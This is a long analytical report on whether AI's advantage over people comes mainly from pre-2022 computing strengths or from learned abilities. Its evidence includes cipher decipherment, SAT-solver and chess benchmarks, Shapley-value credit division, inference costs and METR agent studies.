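# Whether AI's advantages over people come mainly from what computers could already do before 2022

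## The claim, and what computers could do before 2022

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform people at many tasks, from predicting the shapes of proteins to rewriting large programs, and observers disagree about why. Computers have calculated faster than people since the 1940s, and have stored more than anyone can remember for nearly as long. Some think AI's advantage comes mainly from these old strengths. Others point to abilities that machines acquired much more recently, such as making sense of a request in ordinary language or judging which of several ideas is worth trying. If the advantage comes mainly from the old strengths, people should stay ahead at tasks that depend more on judgement than on the volume of work. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason to expect that lead to last.

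Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs). A language model predicts text using a neural network, a very large mathematical function made up of simple connected units. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, hold what the model has learned. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) describes how a network starts with virtually no information about its task, and how training scores its outputs against correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. For a language model, the correct answer is usually the next token in a real piece of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, but they never write the rules of a language such as French into it.

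A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output. An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a programming environment, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

### A coded letter from 1809

On 30 September 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, announced that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had deciphered a military letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's commanders. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church supplied one prompt and one image, and the job took six hours.

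The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) describes how Astra worked from a blurry reproduction of the message in a 1969 French army journal. Astra transcribed about 1,300 hand-drawn marks and sorted them into 155 distinct signs. The cipher was homophonic, which means that several signs can stand for the same common letter. This defeats the simplest attack, matching the most frequent sign to the most frequent letter. Astra then connected the message to a partial key that a historian, Daniel Tant, had catalogued but nobody had linked to it. The key gave 33 letter values. Astra's own solver worked out the rest, except for five signs that occur only once and remain ambiguous.

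Both explanations account for part of this. A cipher solver typically tries many assignments of letters to signs and keeps those that yield plausible text, and computers have done that kind of search for decades. But no one has written down a full set of rules for reading smudged handwriting, and models learned to do it by training on images. The link to Tant's key seems to have required both kinds of ability, since somebody or something had to search a lot of material and recognize that this item was relevant.

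Church credits AI mainly with a strength that computers already had. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told the news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). In Church's account, traditional methods work perfectly well but take so much labour that historians leave many ciphers alone. The letter had been ignored in an online archive, and AFP estimated that solving it without digital tools could have taken weeks, so it went unsolved for 217 years much more because of neglect than difficulty.

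The timing of other solutions complicates that account. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in mid-October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Hobbyists had owned fast computers for decades, and this community had been using them to work on the list. If speed and tirelessness were enough, many of these ciphers should have been solved earlier. But a cheap source of labour would also produce a sudden run of solutions to neglected puzzles, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking to direct it. The run of solutions shows that something changed in 2026, but it doesn't by itself show whether the change was new skill or only cheaper labour.

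### Two views and a middle position

In this report, *older computing abilities* are what ordinary computers did better than people before 2022: fast exact calculation, storage, copying, scanning data and exhaustive search. A *learned ability* is a skill that a model acquired by training on data or by practice, without anyone programming it step by step. The *older-abilities view* is that AI's advantages over people come mainly from older computing abilities, and the *learned-abilities view* is that they come mainly from learned abilities.

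Another position, between these two, is that neither ingredient would have produced the advantage alone. Another puzzle solved in October 2026 is an example. Widely used cryptographic standards rest on certain "seed" numbers, which the US National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The best available story was that an employee had generated them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's model Claude found the real origin. As Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the seeds came from a standard random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a prize for the answer, wrote a short program that reproduces them.

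Those two years contain about 63 million seconds. An ordinary computer could have tried every one of them long before 2022, so people already had enough computing power. But they were searching among English sentences, where no amount of power would have helped. Even the correct guess would have been little use without a computer to try the millions of starting times.

Schneier (2018), a security specialist, anticipated a version of the joint-product position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*. He divided security work into what computers did well and what people did well. Computers could launch an attack in milliseconds and scan code for known kinds of flaw. People could tell a real attack from a false alarm and find new kinds of flaw, but they were slow, got bored, and could keep only a few data points in their heads. Schneier imagined AI doing the human part of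 the work at computer speed. If that has happened, AI combines a speed computers already had with work that is new to them, and it is hard to say which accounts for its advantage over people.

### Granger's case for the old strengths

Richard Granger of Dartmouth College directly stated the view that AI's advantages come mainly from older computer abilities before ChatGPT was released, when GPT-3 was the newest language model to discuss. *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, written for an OECD volume on AI and skills, concludes that AIs beat people "in much the way that computers have always outperformed humans", that is, in large-scale calculation and data analysis.

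The argument starts with AI's successes at tasks like games and product recommendations, where someone can specify the outcome in advance, such as a win or a sale. Granger says systems master such tasks by memorising and processing millions of instances. Game programs train on the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of human lifetimes of play, whereas people learn difficult things from very little data. On other tasks, the systems made errors that no person would make. A partly automated car drove at high speed into the side of a truck that its software had apparently mistaken for sky. Image classifiers identified coloured static as a cheetah or an armadillo.

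Granger's best example is handwriting. By the late 1990s researchers were reporting recognition rates such as 91.4 per cent and thought the problem was nearly solved. Websites then began using CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to read distorted letters, to keep automated programs out. People read the letters easily, but recognition software failed badly. By Granger's count, 14 years passed before anyone published a method that could reliably read many of the popular versions. The high scores had shown how well the software handled examples like those it had already seen, but they gave much less evidence of whether it could read.

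This argument combines two claims. The first, a forecast, has held up badly, unlike the second. Granger thought AI was "nowhere close" to outperforming people in general, and expected it to lag in reasoning and common sense for many years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among AI's recent feats the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A system that only memorised and generalised slightly could not have done this.

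The other claim explains the successes, and it could be right even if the forecast is wrong. A defender might count converting half a million lines of code as large-scale data processing, but then "data analysis" would cover anything a computer does with data, including learning from it, and no result could count against the claim. Granger already leans toward this broad definition by treating game programs that learned from millions of games as examples of an old strength. Storing the same games in a database does not make the database any better at playing. It seems more useful to count processing the examples as an older ability and the resulting playing skill as a learned one.

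### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

In *Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) divide AI's advantages more finely, into four dimensions. They argue that AI replaces people where it has an advantage in at least one of them. Computers already had some of these advantages before 2022, but not all.

Computers were already faster than people before 2022. One example is sharpening blurry images, which people can do well with the right tools but far too slowly for video. The networks that do it had to learn how, but their advantage over a person is speed. Computers could also already work at a much larger scale. A human marketer can judge who might respond to an advertisement, but software makes that judgement for every product and every user, thousands of times a second, because copies of a program can run anywhere.

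The advantage now called scope is new, although the word was applied to computers earlier. When Schneier wrote in 2018 that computers traditionally excel at "speed, scale, and scope", his examples were of software searching code and network traffic for particular patterns. By 2025 scope meant the range of different skills in a single system, which can converse on any topic, write verse in any style and program in any language. Schneier and Sanders grant that a specialist may beat the model at each of these skills, but no single person could match it across all of them. Search engines had covered every topic for years, but they could only find text that someone had already written.

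Sophistication, the capacity to weigh more factors than a person can, has come from both programming and training. In the 1990s, the chess computer Deep Blue used a programmed search to look a dozen or more moves ahead. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, gets its sophistication from training. It replaced programs built on physics with a network of 93 million learned numbers that, according to Schneier and Sanders, does not account for physical laws.

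They add a remark that favours the older-abilities view more than the four dimensions do. They say accuracy is not what sets AI apart, because being "merely good and fast" is often enough. On this account, a learned skill makes the machine passable, and speed, which computers already had, gives it the advantage. This was a fair description of many uses in June 2025, when they expected organisations to keep human specialists for the best code. But it assumes that models are no better than passable. A year later, Genewein and colleagues described current models as already superhuman in many respects. Where a model's individual answers are better than an expert's, speed alone cannot explain its advantage.

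### What grows with more computing power

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned with what might follow human-level AI. Along the way they tabulate six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- Input and output speed: a current LLM can take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed, which more hardware can raise by running steps faster or by running more of them side by side.
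- Working memory and memorisation, including the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet.
- Substrate independence, meaning that the same system can move from one computer to another.
- Lossless replication, which copies a system's accumulated experience along with its code.
- High-bandwidth sharing of experience, so that what one copy learns can go directly into training the others.

At first sight, this strongly supports the view that AI's advantages come mainly from older abilities. An office computer in 2010 already offered speed, storage, copying and portability. Only sharing experience clearly requires a system that learns. Memorising the internet is a borderline case, because a model keeps what it memorises in trained weights, while a disk keeps a copy.

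Genewein and colleagues, however, chose the properties in the table to argue that the gap between machines and people will widen, because these properties improve with more computing power in ways that biology cannot match. They were not trying to explain why AI beats people today. An office computer in 2010 had most of these properties but could not write a competent paragraph. The properties multiply whatever a system can already do, so ten thousand copies of a program that cannot read a blurred letter still cannot read it.

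Rothschild begins with the first modern computers, which in the mid-twentieth century did calculations far faster and more accurately than people. For decades, their successors did more of the same. Rothschild writes that the last few years brought a "sea change" in the *kind* of task computers can perform, which now includes recognising objects and voices, generating images, playing strategic games, and the many things LLMs do with text. In Rothschild's view, this change depended on researchers finding ways to recast very different problems so that data could supply graded corrections for a network to learn from. Faster hardware and larger datasets, which popular accounts credit, also mattered, but Rothschild thinks they would have made little difference without this conceptual step.

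This is good evidence that learned abilities are real and recent, but it doesn't establish the learned-abilities view, which is a claim about what puts AI ahead of people. A machine might learn a new kind of task to an ordinary human standard and then outperform people only because it can work all night. Rothschild is asking what AI can teach us about human learning, which doesn't require settling this point.

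### The inventory before 2022

What, then, was the old kind of task? The main entries are easy to date.

The first thing computers did well was arithmetic. ENIAC, completed in 1945 at the University of Pennsylvania, performed about 5,000 additions a second. By 2020 the fastest supercomputer, Fugaku in Japan, performed more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. Simulation soon followed arithmetic. In 1950 a team used ENIAC to make the first computer weather forecasts, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. Researchers later used faster machines to simulate climate, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

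Databases took their modern form after 1970, when Edgar Codd at IBM proposed storing records in tables that a user could query without knowing how the machine had arranged them. Large-scale web search arrived in the 1990s, with AltaVista in 1995 and Google in 1998. Search engines of that period indexed the words on every page they could reach, then ranked the matches by fixed formulas, such as Google's, which used the links between pages.

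Computers were also contributing to mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand configurations, then used a computer to check that no counterexample could contain any of them. The check took more than a thousand hours of machine time. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, producing a proof that filled 200 terabytes.

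In all these cases, people supplied the method and the machine carried it out. Appel and Haken had the idea that reduced an infinite number of maps to a finite list, and the computer went through the list. As late as 2018, Schneier wrote that computers, "so far, at least", were bad at what people did well, which included being creative, adapting and understanding context. The 1809 letter looks different because Church supplied an image and an instruction, and Astra both chose the method and carried it out.

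### Why 2022 is an awkward boundary

The technology behind modern AI is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, though most people date modern AI from that release. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had learned from human games and from playing itself, beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. AlphaFold 2 won the main international contest in protein structure prediction in 2020. GPT-3 was writing fluent English that same year, and in 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, which turned descriptions in ordinary language into working code. ChatGPT itself ran on a descendant of GPT-3. The main change in November 2022 was that anyone could use such a model by typing into a box.

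Some items in the inventory were no longer purely programmed by 2022. Google added a learned component to its search ranking in 2015, so web search worked differently in 2021 than it had in 1998.

The phrase "what computers could already do before 2022" can therefore be read by date or by type. If it is read by date, it includes AlphaGo and GPT-3, and someone could defend the older-abilities view by pointing out that computers were writing essays in 2020. This would make the view easier to defend but much less interesting, because its defenders would be crediting AI's success to the same skills as their opponents. If it is read by type, the phrase means the programmed abilities in the inventory, whatever the year.

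| | Programmed step by step | Learned from data or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Arithmetic, databases, the first web search engines, the computer checks in the four-colour proof, weather simulation | AlphaGo (2016), GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (2020), Codex (2021) |
| 2022 and after | The same kinds of software on faster machines, including Valsorda's program for reproducing the seeds | ChatGPT (2022), GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

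The reading by type is the one worth testing. It compares programmed abilities with learned ones, regardless of date. AlphaGo's ability to pick out promising moves counts as learned, although it dates from 2016. If a new supercomputer finishes a calculation in a second, that counts as a programmed ability, even though no earlier machine could have run it so fast. Systems that combine the two types are harder to classify, and by 2026 they were common. In the work on Marmont's letter, for example, a learned model selected a solver for the job, and the solver was an old kind of program.

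## How to divide an advantage between two causes

When Astra ran an old kind of solver on the letter to Marmont, a learned ability and an older computing ability both went into one result. Saying that such a result comes "mainly" from one of them requires a rule for dividing the credit. The easiest case is one where the causes multiply. Imagine three workers with a large supply of similar problems, and suppose that

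results per hour = attempts per hour × chance of success per attempt.

Attempts per hour stand for speed, an older ability. The chance of success stands for skill.

| | Attempts per hour | Chance of success per attempt | Results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Language model | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Old search program | 1,000,000 | One in a billion | 0.001 |

The model beats the person 100 to 1 with 1,000 times the speed and a tenth of the skill, so that lead comes entirely from speed. It beats the old program 10,000 to 1 with a thousandth of the speed and ten million times the skill, so that lead comes entirely from skill. Whether AI's advantage comes from speed or skill therefore depends on whether we compare it with a human expert or with older software.

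Logarithms turn these products into sums, so each cause can be given a share of the lead. The model leads the person by two factors of ten, because speed adds three and skill subtracts one. Speed therefore accounts for 150 per cent of the lead and skill for minus 50 per cent. Speed's share exceeds 100 per cent because the model's lower skill reduces its lead.

The shares also depend on what one measures. Suppose there is only one problem to solve and each attempt is independent of the others. Within an hour the person has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and the model has a more than 99.99 per cent chance, so the model's lead is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct pass@k. In practice attempts are rarely independent, and a model that misunderstands a problem may fail a thousand times for the same reason. The model in the table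 also produces 990 wrong answers an hour, so its ten right ones are of little use without a verifier, a procedure that checks proposed answers.

Published measurements of AI progress depend on the comparison in the same way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how far better methods have reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard. They considered a series of models trained with more computation each year, all using a refined version of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when they are compared with the LSTM, an older design, but stays at a factor of two when they are compared with a plain transformer.

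### When each cause depends on the other

In the table, a thousandfold increase in speed is worth a factor of 1,000 whatever the worker's skill. But often the value of one cause depends on the other. For example, given 100 problems and a fixed time limit, an unskilled machine might solve none, whether it is slow or fast. A skilled machine might solve 10 if it is slow and all 100 if it is fast.

The credit now depends on which cause is added first. If speed comes first, it contributes nothing and skill then contributes 100. If skill comes first, it contributes 10 and speed then contributes 90. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together, averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders. Speed gets (0 + 90) ÷ 2 = 45, and skill gets (100 + 10) ÷ 2 = 55. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described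 the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Under this rule, the shares always add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal shares, and a cause that never changes a result gets nothing. It is the only rule that meets these requirements along with one more, on how to combine separate games. But someone still has to choose what goes into the calculation. If speed alone had solved 20 problems, the shares would be 55 for speed and 45 for skill, and speed would replace skill as the "main" cause, even though the complete machine would still solve the same 100 problems.

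The split also depends on how many causes are listed. Suppose someone divides skill into understanding a problem and judging which steps are promising, each useless without the other. Each then gets 35, so skill gets 70 and speed gets 30. Someone else might instead divide speed into a fast processor and a large memory, both necessary for the extra 90 problems. Each of those gets 30, so the older abilities get 60 and skill gets 40, even though the machine is the same. For the same reason, nobody can settle the matter by counting entries in a list such as the six digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues tabulate.

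Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, measured all four combinations for a real task. SAT solvers search for values of many true-or-false variables that make a long logical formula true. The team ran three older solvers and three newer ones on two computers built 20 years apart, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

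| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The newer computer alone added 13.7 percentage points and the newer solvers alone added 20.5. Together they added 69.2, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The Shapley value divides this into 31 points for hardware and 38 for software, which happens to be the same 45 to 55 split as in the invented example.

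The results are more extreme for individual solvers. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one. MapleSat19, which won a solver competition in 2019, solved 77 on the old machine and 195 on the new one. Compared with Grasp on the old machine, new hardware alone added 3 problems, new software alone added 4, and the two together added 122. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19 did so badly on the old machine partly because it is heavily tuned for modern hardware. People wrote the methods of all six solvers, so the experiment compares hardware with programming and doesn't measure learned ability.

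Researchers have also applied the Shapley value to language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in predicting text to larger training runs and 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found the two about equally important.

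The figures for language models measure how much each cause contributed to the models' skills, not to their advantage over people. They therefore don't support the older-abilities view, even though arithmetic is the oldest computing ability. Developers used the extra arithmetic to train the models, which made them better at predicting text, a learned ability.

### Bricks and mortar

Some critics think that dividing credit between interacting causes is a mistake under any rule. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide a person's height into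 some inches due to genes and others due to environment.

In the example with 100 problems, skill alone solved 10 and the other 90 needed both skill and speed. The Shapley value divides those 90 equally between the two. This equal split is a rule of the method, not a measurement of how much speed contributed.

Scientists often try to avoid this difficulty by asking what explains the differences within a population. Lewontin's reply is that the answer then depends on which population they study. The leading AI models, for instance, run on broadly similar chips, so most of the difference between their scores presumably comes from training. An analysis of those scores would attribute almost none of the difference to speed, even if speed were the reason every model outperformed people. Lewontin preferred what geneticists call a norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for each combination of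 causes, as the SAT-solving table does on a small scale.

Lewontin allowed that shares are meaningful in one case, when effects add, so that a better program raises the score by the same number of points on any computer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found something close to this in the initial training of language models. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and datasets released between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The sum of a separate effect for each design and each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

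But Lewontin also warned that studying a narrow range of conditions usually hides interactions, and these were very small models. Patel and Han themselves think that better designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that no small experiment could detect. Gundlach and colleagues did find such an interaction. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Their extrapolation to a factor of several hundred for the training runs of 2023 is much less secure. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, extending the trend to the largest runs takes it about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

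*Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, separates the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which cause made the greater difference. When causes interact, the first question may have no answer, but the second can still have one, provided we say what we would change and what we would hold fixed.

### Why the advantage appeared only recently

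Supporters of the learned-abilities view point to timing. Computers were fast, tireless and easy to copy long before they could write a competent program or essay. AI's advantage at such tasks appeared only recently, so these supporters argue that the older abilities were not enough to produce it.

This is a good argument against the claim that older abilities were sufficient. It's a weaker argument about which cause matters more, because the result depends on which cause came first. In the example with 100 problems, speed came first and skill second, so skill gets credit for all 100. If a slow but skilful machine had existed in 1950 and fast processors had arrived last year, speed would get credit for 90 of the 100 by the same reasoning.

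Defenders of the older-abilities view can also reply that computing power was growing all along. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train language models grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Some of that growth came from faster chips, and some from companies buying far more of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites two AI researchers who linked progress in AI to computing power. Hans Moravec observed in 1998 that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers' hardware does. Richard Sutton concluded in 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this account, machines overtook people when the hardware became powerful enough and someone was willing to pay for it.

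Sutton's general methods, however, were search and learning, and the two views disagree about how much each contributed. A millionfold increase in computation supports the older-abilities view if it went into searching more possibilities, but most of the growth Ho and colleagues describe went into learning.

Chess is a cleaner case because people can still run the old programs. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a later version of the free program Stockfish plays as well as Deep Blue did, on a desktop processor from 1994. Good enough hardware was therefore on sale three years before the match, but a good enough program for it did not yet exist. That program was conventional chess software, which people improved by hand, so an ability can arrive late because a method was missing, even if a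 machine did not have to learn that method.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 to estimate how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. Over those years, a good desktop computer became about eight times as fast at running the program. Giving the old version eight times the computation closed half of the gap between the versions on one rating scale and 30 per cent on another. Hardware's share therefore depends on the scale, even in chess, where both programs are available and every game has a definite score.

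### When people are simply bad at the task

Newman (2025) points out in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that the advantage may have more to do with people than with the machine, though each of these calculations treats it as a property of the machine. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A cheap phone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime because, Newman argues, the brain did not evolve for this task.

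Chess is less one-sided. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips and won its six-game match by only two games to one, with three draws. Today Stockfish on a laptop would easily beat any human player, but it can't do a lifetime's worth of human chess in one second. Newman's explanation is that chess depends partly on complex strategic patterns, which people process fairly well, and partly on exploring thousands of lines of play, which people do poorly. Modern versions of Stockfish combine this search with a neural network that helps judge positions.

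In February 2025, Newman thought many of AI's recent successes resembled computers' success at chess, because the models weren't obviously better than people at judgement but made up for it by working through thousands of reasoning steps and memorising vast numbers of facts. This is close to the older-abilities view, though Newman was unsure whether the models' judgement was also improving.

When people are bad at a task, a machine's advantage doesn't always come from an older ability. People are bad at both long multiplication and predicting how a protein will fold, but machines do the first with an older ability, while AlphaFold 2 does the second with a learned one. The size of a lead is also a poor guide to its cause, because a machine can be millions of times better than people at something trivial and only slightly better at something that took decades of research to automate.

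### Five tests

Sober's question about what makes a difference suggests changing one thing and checking whether the advantage remains. Five changes are especially useful because the two views imply different results for them.

| Change | Prediction of the older-abilities view | Prediction of the learned-abilities view |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person more time | The person catches up, roughly in proportion to the extra time | A gap remains even after weeks or months |
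| Give the person an ordinary computer | Most of the lead disappears | Most of the lead survives |
| Remove the model's tools or extra attempts | The model falls to the human level or below it | The model stays ahead |
| Run older software on the same task | On current hardware, it comes close to the model | It fails, however fast the hardware |
| Use unfamiliar tasks | The lead shrinks, because stored examples no longer help | The lead carries over, at least to related tasks |

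None of these tests is decisive alone. If 100 hours were enough for the person in the opening example to match one hour of the model's work, speed would explain the lead. But people forget things and get tired, so someone who never catches up may lack memory or endurance, which computers already had, rather than skill. Long periods create the opposite problem, because a person who spends a year on a task may catch up by learning a new skill.

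A computer makes up for some of those human limits, but it has to be an ordinary one, without learned components. Current search engines include such components, so a person who uses one is already getting some help from machine learning. The person also has to know how to use the computer. If only a good programmer can match the model, the model has an advantage over everyone else that raw computing power doesn't explain.

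Removing the model's tools or extra attempts is an ablation, an experiment that takes away one component of a system to see how much performance depends on it. The losses from separate ablations needn't add up to the whole advantage, so they can't be read as shares of it. In the example with 100 problems, removing speed loses 90 and removing skill loses 100, a total of 190. Components can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements to language models one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. A "single attempt" is also hard to define, because a model may try and reject many ideas within one long answer.

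Old software is often difficult to run. Fichte and colleagues found that some source code had disappeared and that one well-known solver would no longer start on a modern system. The programs also have to be close enough in strength for a contest to measure the gap between them. In the Stockfish comparison, a recent version first played Rebel 6, a much older program, and won all 1,000 games. That proves Stockfish is better but gives little idea of how much better.

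Unfamiliar tasks help distinguish skill from memorised answers, the explanation Granger emphasised, but they distinguish skill from search less well. A program that tries every possibility does just as well on a puzzle nobody has seen before, as long as the puzzle is small enough. A model that keeps its lead on new problems might therefore be reasoning well or only searching fast.

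## Speed, endurance and copying

The clock in a modern AI chip ticks about two billion times a second, while a neuron in the brain fires at most a few hundred times a second. But each tick moves a calculation forward by only one small step, and a language model needs a great many steps to produce a word, so the difference doesn't mean that a machine thinks millions of times as fast as a person.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to write each token, each weight is one byte, and the chip can fetch eight terabytes a second from its memory. The chip can then read all the weights 80 times a second, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second for one user, or one token every 25 million clock ticks. Spreading the model across several chips makes it faster, but far less than a million times faster.

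The model can't write all its tokens at once, because each one depends on those before it. But it has the whole input from the start, so the chip can process thousands of input tokens in a single pass through the weights. One machine can also serve many people at once, which makes the model cheaper, because it can apply the weights it has fetched to 100 people's requests before fetching more. In the example, the machine would write 8,000 tokens a second in total, but each person would still get only 80.

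Prices reflect this difference between reading and writing. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts and bills for two sets of runs by GPT-6 Astra, and only an output price of about $50 per million tokens fits both bills. Cached input is text the model has already processed, for which the provider has kept the intermediate results. If it costs a tenth as much as new input, new input costs about $11 per million tokens.

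The table uses those prices to compare a person and a model that each read a 60,000-word report (about 80,000 tokens) and write a 1,500-word summary (about 2,000 tokens). The speeds are round numbers, and the person earns $50 an hour. Actual speeds vary so much with provider and setup that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a non-profit that tests AI agents, doesn't give exact running times.

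| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 240 words a minute | 10,000 tokens a second |
| Time to read the report | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Writing speed | 20 words a minute | 60 tokens a second |
| Time to write the summary | 1 hour 15 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Cost | About $270 | About $1 |

The model reads nearly 1,900 times as fast as the person but writes only 135 times as fast. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. If this one wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the job would take about six minutes and cost about $2, and the model would be about 50 times as fast as the person overall, down from roughly 470 times.

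Some of an agent's speed comes from learned ability rather than hardware. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents write code faster, but METR attributes much of the difference to their taking fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and they need to look up fewer things. An expert programmer is faster than a beginner on the same laptop for the same reasons. Comparing completion times therefore overstates the advantage that agents get from hardware alone.

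### Copying a skilled worker

People have copied software since the first programs, and a model's weights can be copied the same way because they are also a file. A trillion one-byte weights take up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection could transfer in under 15 minutes. Training a second human specialist takes years, and the second learns little faster than the first did.

A provider can often run many agents without copying the model's weights, because one set of weights can serve many requests. Ten agents working on different problems may share the same weights on the same machine. Each extra agent still needs memory for its own context and a share of the computing time, so the number of agents depends on how much hardware someone will pay for.

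By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents had worked less total time than people. For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, with more than two thirds of researchers averaging daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Running several agents at once is less common elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that just over a tenth of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

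These figures measure activity rather than useful output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless program adds a full workday to the total. But they do show that companies now run copies of an agent to do work they previously had to hire people for. Web companies were running thousands of copies of their programs long before 2022, but those copies could only repeat work a programmer had already specified.

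Copying helps most when a job splits into independent parts. METR gives the example of solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many copies, or many people, could solve them all in an hour. But a thousand copies may not debug a complex system much faster than one, because each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

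### Giving people more time

One test of the two views is to give people more time and see whether they catch up. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a chip. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. The score measured how much a solution improved on the starting one.

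Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite the main result in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so nobody worked that long without stopping.

This is what the older-abilities view predicts. The agents could produce and test ideas quickly while people were still getting to know the problem, but people gained more from additional time. The agents' ability to work without tiring therefore seems to have been worth little in 2024. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar weakness in models tested on Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of running a small business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a failure loop and never recovered, and these failures had no clear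 connection with running out of context.

METR has since included RE-Bench problems in a larger collection of software tasks and adopted a different measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. An agent's speed doesn't affect its score, provided it stays within METR's limits on time and tokens. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

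A rise of that size is hard to explain by faster hardware, but the evidence for the longest tasks is limited. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Time horizons also do not repeat the RE-Bench contest, in which people and agents had equal time to keep improving a solution, but they do show that the RE-Bench result no longer describes what agents can finish.

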